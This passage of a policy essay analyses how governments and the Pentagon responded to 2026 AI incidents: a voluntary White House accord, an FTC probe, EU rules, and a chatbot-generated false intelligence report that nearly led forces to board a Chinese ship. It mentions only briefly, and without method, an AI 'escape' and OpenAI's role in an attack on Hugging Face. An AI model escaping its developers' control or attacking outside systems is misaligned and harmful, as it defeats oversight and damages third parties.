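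After the July incidents, President Trump resisted calls for restraint. Amodei published his appeal for a slower pace on 12 September. Within two days Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that he also called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that China would benefit from American restrictions.

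Trump and Vice President JD Vance also said they doubted the sincerity of the executives who wanted a slowdown, according to *Yapay zekâ Pentagon’u köşeye sıkıştırdı*, a Türkiye Gazetesi report based on the Washington Post. Thickstun saw OpenAI's warning as a sales pitch too, but people who suspect this can also ignore the warning.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Auditors cost money, so the accord could raise civilian safety investment a little.

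The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to hand over documents. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have been a response to the summer's incidents.

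New York had also settled the terms of its RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, by April 2026, although developers did not have to start registering until November and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The maximum fine is $3 million for a repeat violation. In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the leader can slow a race, but $3 million is trivial for companies that spend billions of dollars renting computing power.

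The European Union has stronger powers. On 2 August 2026, under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators had set that date two years earlier. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, another European law came into force that postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One change tightened the rules and the other loosened them within a week, so their timing alone does not show that the Hugging Face attack caused either.

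The British government's update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive one.

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a new agreement with China that includes a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel resembles the hotline of 1963 in that each side can warn the other without giving anything up, but it could still help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

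The table separates the measures that bind someone from those that don't.

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | Link to investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity order | 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Some spending on cyber defence |
| EU information powers | 2 August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | Possible fines |
| Sanders's pause bill | Introduced 23 September 2026 | Nobody unless it passes | Would halt advanced development |
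| US–China dialogue | Announced 25 September 2026 | Nobody | None directly |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Nobody in law | Auditors and internal controls |
| FTC inquiry | Confirmed 30 September 2026 | Companies that receive legal demands | Legal costs and risk |
| RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | Compliance costs, small fines |

All the binding measures in the table originated before the July disclosures, while the newer ones are voluntary or haven't passed. Only Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would directly limit capability investment, and MeriTalk notes that he was promoting the idea before he introduced it. This supports Soares's prediction of little change better than lc's prediction of a crackdown, although lc was writing about disasters and nobody died in the July attack. Congress also rarely passes a major law within five months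 of an incident.

Trump's proposed "AI Force" might attract new public money. He suggested it on 21 September, modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term (Graham (2026), in *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*). In a social media post quoted in Graham (2026), in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*, he promised to "cherish it, help it, and watch over it" and to look "for BAD". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

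A president who wants one body both to promote AI and to police it could end up increasing investment in both capability and safety, or only in capability. The new force's budget could also overstate any increase. Most of the Space Force's early money and staff came from the Air Force, and part of NASA's first budget came from an older agency. If the government gives the new force a billion dollars by moving existing AI offices into it, total investment hasn't risen.

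Analysts on ChinaTalk's defence podcast *WarTalk* doubted that a separate branch made sense for a technology that every part of the armed forces is supposed to use. They saw more value in a version that would set benchmarks for the other branches. Such a version would be much cheaper and closer to safety investment.

### The Pentagon's course before the incidents

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched an "AI Acceleration Strategy", promising to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers, focus our investments" (Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*). The plan was to give advanced AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff at every classification level, and to build AI into intelligence, battlefield management and decision-making. An accompanying memo told the department to become "AI-first" (Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to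 start a war with China*).

The US military was already contracting with AI companies before 2026. In July 2025 Google won a contract worth up to $200 million, and at the end of that year Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that lets staff use commercial AI models for research, documents and image analysis, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Engadget lists a reported deal for SpaceXAI's Grok in February 2026 and agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May.

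By September, as many as two million people a week were using GenAI.mil. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that "maybe 80,000 folks" in the whole department had used AI before the platform's release. That is a 25-fold increase in users, but it is a poor measure of spending because one contract can cover any number of users.

Having more users can increase the risk of serious errors. Suppose that one query in a million produces a serious error that nobody catches, and that each user makes one query a week that matters. The military would then suffer such an error about every twelve weeks with 80,000 users, and two a week with two million. The tool would have to become 25 times as reliable to keep these errors as infrequent as before.

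Safety investment had not kept up with the Pentagon's AI ambitions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress. In 2022 the Pentagon had put one office in charge of overseeing its responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

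That month the Pentagon also punished one of its suppliers, Anthropic, for refusing to remove two limits on the use of its Claude models, one against fully autonomous weapons and one against mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude (Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle*, an opinion piece by a former Pentagon official). The Pentagon held that commanders must be free to use AI for every lawful purpose without asking a company's permission.

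According to Engadget, the ban was brief. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that Central Command used Claude through the Maven targeting system in its war against Iran. But the episode gave other suppliers a reason not to insist on limits.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an account of a near miss that spring, during the Iran war. An intelligence report had claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the report and found that it was wrong.

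CNN's four sources were anonymous. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling of their account of the cause. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and put it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

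The second use may have done as much damage as the first. An analyst who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen is likely to treat it as something to check, but when the same answer reaches commanders in the format they receive every day, it looks as though somebody has already checked it. This resembles the shared weaknesses Sagan found in backup systems, because the step that normally makes an analyst review the evidence had also been given to a machine.

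CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference between the two may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, and that it remained committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The public evidence for the episode therefore comes only from CNN's sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other outlets repeated CNN's story, so they don't corroborate it.

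One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge would have been a serious incident, but governments have resolved worse ones without going to war. In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, and the two countries settled the matter in eleven days.

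The event could not serve as a public warning until September, when the public learned of it. Some military officials had known since the spring, so it failed Birkland's test that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time. Because the boarding never took place, no outsider had evidence to bring home, whereas the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* did. A study of the event's effect on spending would therefore need two dates, the spring for people inside the military and 18 September for everyone else.

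Both readings of a near miss that Gwern describes fit this incident. A relaxed official can say that someone checked the report in time, while an alarmed one can reply that nobody checked it until aircraft had taken off. The alarmed reading gains some support from The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which reports that a source told CNN similar AI errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Intelligence officials also said that rapid AI adoption pressures analysts to produce more, faster, and that no single set of guidelines governs how they use AI.

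The story is a less clear argument for halting AI development than it may seem, because no system escaped human control. The chatbot made a mistake and people believed it. Requiring analysts to verify and label whatever AI produces would be a military investment in safety, while buying a more accurate chatbot would be an investment in capability. Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to argue for the second remedy after a disaster, and a Pentagon committed to "AI-first" would probably accept it.

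### What defence officials and their critics said

Defence officials answered calls for a slowdown by talking about China. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said winning the AI race was probably among the most important things for the United States, militarily and economically, and that the country could not lose it. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported his remarks, citing Politico. Stanley said on 23 September that although any technology carries risks, "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

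Stanley's phrase assumes that a slowdown would be one-sided, but Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint one. The officials rejected a one-sided slowdown, as Tan's competitors do, but did not address the agreement that would make restraint stable in the RAND report's version of the game. In their defence, they don't negotiate treaties, and nobody had yet shown how either government would verify compliance with one.

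These statements don't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind. Rockefeller was already talking about satellites this way more than two years before Sputnik, and Hegseth's strategy was already aiming for military dominance in AI in January. The events of September also came too close together to tell what the officials were reacting to: Amodei's essay on the 12th, CNN's story on the 18th, OpenAI's second escape on the 20th and Xi's visit a few days later. Stanley's remarks, at least, were about the slowdown rather than the ship.

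Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's cyber defence, drew a different lesson. According to Türkiye Gazetesi, he said that vulnerabilities had increased tenfold as AI advanced, and that the department had put off maintaining its systems for too long. He concluded, roughly translated back from the Turkish, that "enough is enough". Part of the increase may come from AI finding old flaws faster, which is harmful only if attackers find them first. Of these officials, Stanton made the clearest call for new money. Repairing old networks to keep out AI-assisted hackers would count as safety investment.

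Critics in Congress focused on oversight. Senator Richard Blumenthal said a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems is as possible at the Pentagon as anywhere else, and that the department had so far avoided its responsibility to assess the risk. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for immediate legislation to create new review procedures and give human judgement a role in the decisions of autonomous systems. Népszava reported both responses.

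After CNN's story, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, which summarises the letter, also cites reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike in Minab, Iran. The senators criticised the government for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 rules for AI in national security, and for treating such rules as an obstacle. Gulf News notes that the material they released did not independently establish either failure.

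On 29 October, the senior Democrats on two House committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They cited the ship and the strike on a school in Minab, and asked about contracts with AI suppliers, record-keeping and protection against hackers (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

Minab is an awkward case for theories of warning shots. A strike on a school does far more harm than an abandoned boarding and is much harder to hide, yet the letters give the two events equal weight. Clear attribution may have made up for the boarding's lack of victims. Everyone in CNN's account agrees that a chatbot made the mistake in that case, while the role of AI in Minab depends on reports about one source of data among many.

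All these critics are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Republicans controlled both chambers in the autumn of 2026. The minority can write letters but usually can't issue subpoenas or bring a bill to a vote. A Republican senator, Josh Hawley, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 9 September, but investigating a company is politically easier than investigating a defence department run by one's own party in wartime.

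### Military budgets and contracts

The Pentagon plans its budgets long before each fiscal year starts in October. In June 2025 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the first time it had listed that category separately. In January 2026 Trump called for a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, about 50% more than the year before. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* mentions that Meink was already answering lawmakers' questions about the 2027 request in June 2026. So neither request can be a response to the events of July or September.

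Congress can amend the annual defence authorisation bill late in the year, so the bill could reflect a reaction to the incidents. It mainly sets policy and recommends sums, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. A new rule on AI in the bill would be evidence of restraint in how the military uses the technology, but a larger recommended sum would not show that anyone had spent it.

The long-term plans also continued. In a keynote address, Meink said that by 2032 the air force would have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. He also wanted 100 of a cheaper uncrewed model by 2029 and 500 by 2032. Special operations forces would be able to launch thousands of autonomous one-way attack weapons. Meink justified the plans partly by the threat from rivals' AI, but the Air Force had chosen the two companies building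 the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft in April 2024, well before the incidents.

Meink has also given the officials in charge of 26 groups of programmes nearly all the decision-making power the law allows, so that they can buy faster. That could speed up investment without changing the total. It could also make later budgets change sooner after an incident, whether out of caution or out of alarm about a rival.

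All the contracts named earlier date from May 2026 or before. Headline values are also a poor guide to spending. The $200 million for Google, for example, was a ceiling, and the government may order much less.

The Iran war makes any change in the spending totals hard to interpret. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute estimated on ChinaTalk's podcast in late September that about 40% of the navy's ships at sea were in the Middle East. Paying for a war and replacing its missiles can crowd out spending on new technology. The war was also a major demonstration of military AI, as Hegseth boasted that his forces were using "every tool of AI" in it. The podcast's guests expected Democratic gains in the November elections to squeeze the defence budget as well. A cut to an autonomy programme in 2027 could therefore result from war costs or the elections and be unrelated to the Hugging Face incident.

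Other countries publish even less useful spending data. China announces a single figure for its defence budget each March, which grew by 7.2% in each of the three years to 2025. It doesn't list AI spending separately, and foreign analysts think it leaves out a good deal of military research, so even a large Chinese reaction to the American incidents might not show up in it. The next figure isn't due until March 2027. Chinese planners also had more reason to study the American use of AI in the Iran war than to study an attack on a website for developers.

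Britain and NATO had made their main commitments in 2025. NATO bought its own version of Maven in March without publishing the price, and in June the British government promised to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons by 2027. The United States is more open about its spending than either, but it publishes only totals for its intelligence budgets, which may well include funding for the tool that misread the ship's manifest.

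There is therefore no measured effect of the 2026 incidents on military investment. The evidence on operations is somewhat better. AI companies stopped training runs and tests within days of finding a problem, but no comparable pause of GenAI.mil or Maven became public after the spring near miss or CNN's story.

### Secrecy, rivalry and procurement timetables

Three explanations for the difference between the companies and the military are worth testing against these dates.

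Secrecy explains the delay well. No member of Congress demanded an inquiry into the ship before CNN's story, and several did within six weeks of it. Hugging Face, an outside victim, announced the attack on itself within days. But secrecy can't explain why the people who knew carried on. The forces that nearly boarded the ship learned of the mistake in the spring, yet the Pentagon signed up Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Perhaps the news didn't reach the officials who negotiate contracts, which would fit Sagan's argument about unreported near misses.

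Procurement timetables explain why the budgets show no effect, but not why there was no pause, because software doesn't take years to switch off. In February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude over a dispute about contract terms. The government could have suspended the use of chatbots for intelligence reports just as quickly until it had common rules for checking them.

Timetables don't explain why the oversight office was neglected either. Its ten posts were already authorised. At an assumed $250,000 each, filling the seven vacancies would cost $1.75 million a year, or about 0.013% of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. Like McNamara's alternative to airborne alert, this was a cheap response that was ready in advance. It was also a simple thing for Raskin and Garcia to ask about at their briefing.

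The remaining explanation is rivalry, which is the reason the officials themselves gave. It fits the lack of a pause, since a commander who fears falling behind China will accept some errors. The gains from AI can also be very large. The Fox News article cites reports that AI guidance raises the accuracy of drones in Ukraine from 10–20% to as much as 70–80%. A general is unlikely to give one false report about a ship more weight than a gain of that size. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicted that battlefield successes would matter in this way.

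Still, rivalry with China distinguishes the military from the civilian government less clearly than the race models suggest, since Trump also cited China to argue against guardrails for companies. The clearer difference is in who faces consequences for an accident. OpenAI had to deal with a victim that could speak publicly, customers who could leave, and regulators. The Pentagon writes most of its own rules for AI, has no competitor for its budget, and can classify its mistakes. Fear of China gives it a reason to continue, and it can do so easily because it doesn't face the penalties a company would.

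The near miss also shows a weakness in the argument from rivalry, because the error almost caused a confrontation with the country that the Pentagon was hurrying to stay ahead of. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states become more careful when they learn that their technology is riskier than they thought. American officials may not have reached that conclusion, or may have decided that the risk came from one careless analyst.

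The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, will be the first it has prepared since the incidents. If timetables were the main obstacle, the request should include new money for verification, for Stanton's neglected networks and for the oversight office. If rivalry matters more, requested funding for autonomous systems should grow faster than it did before July 2026, and seven positions in the oversight office may still be vacant.
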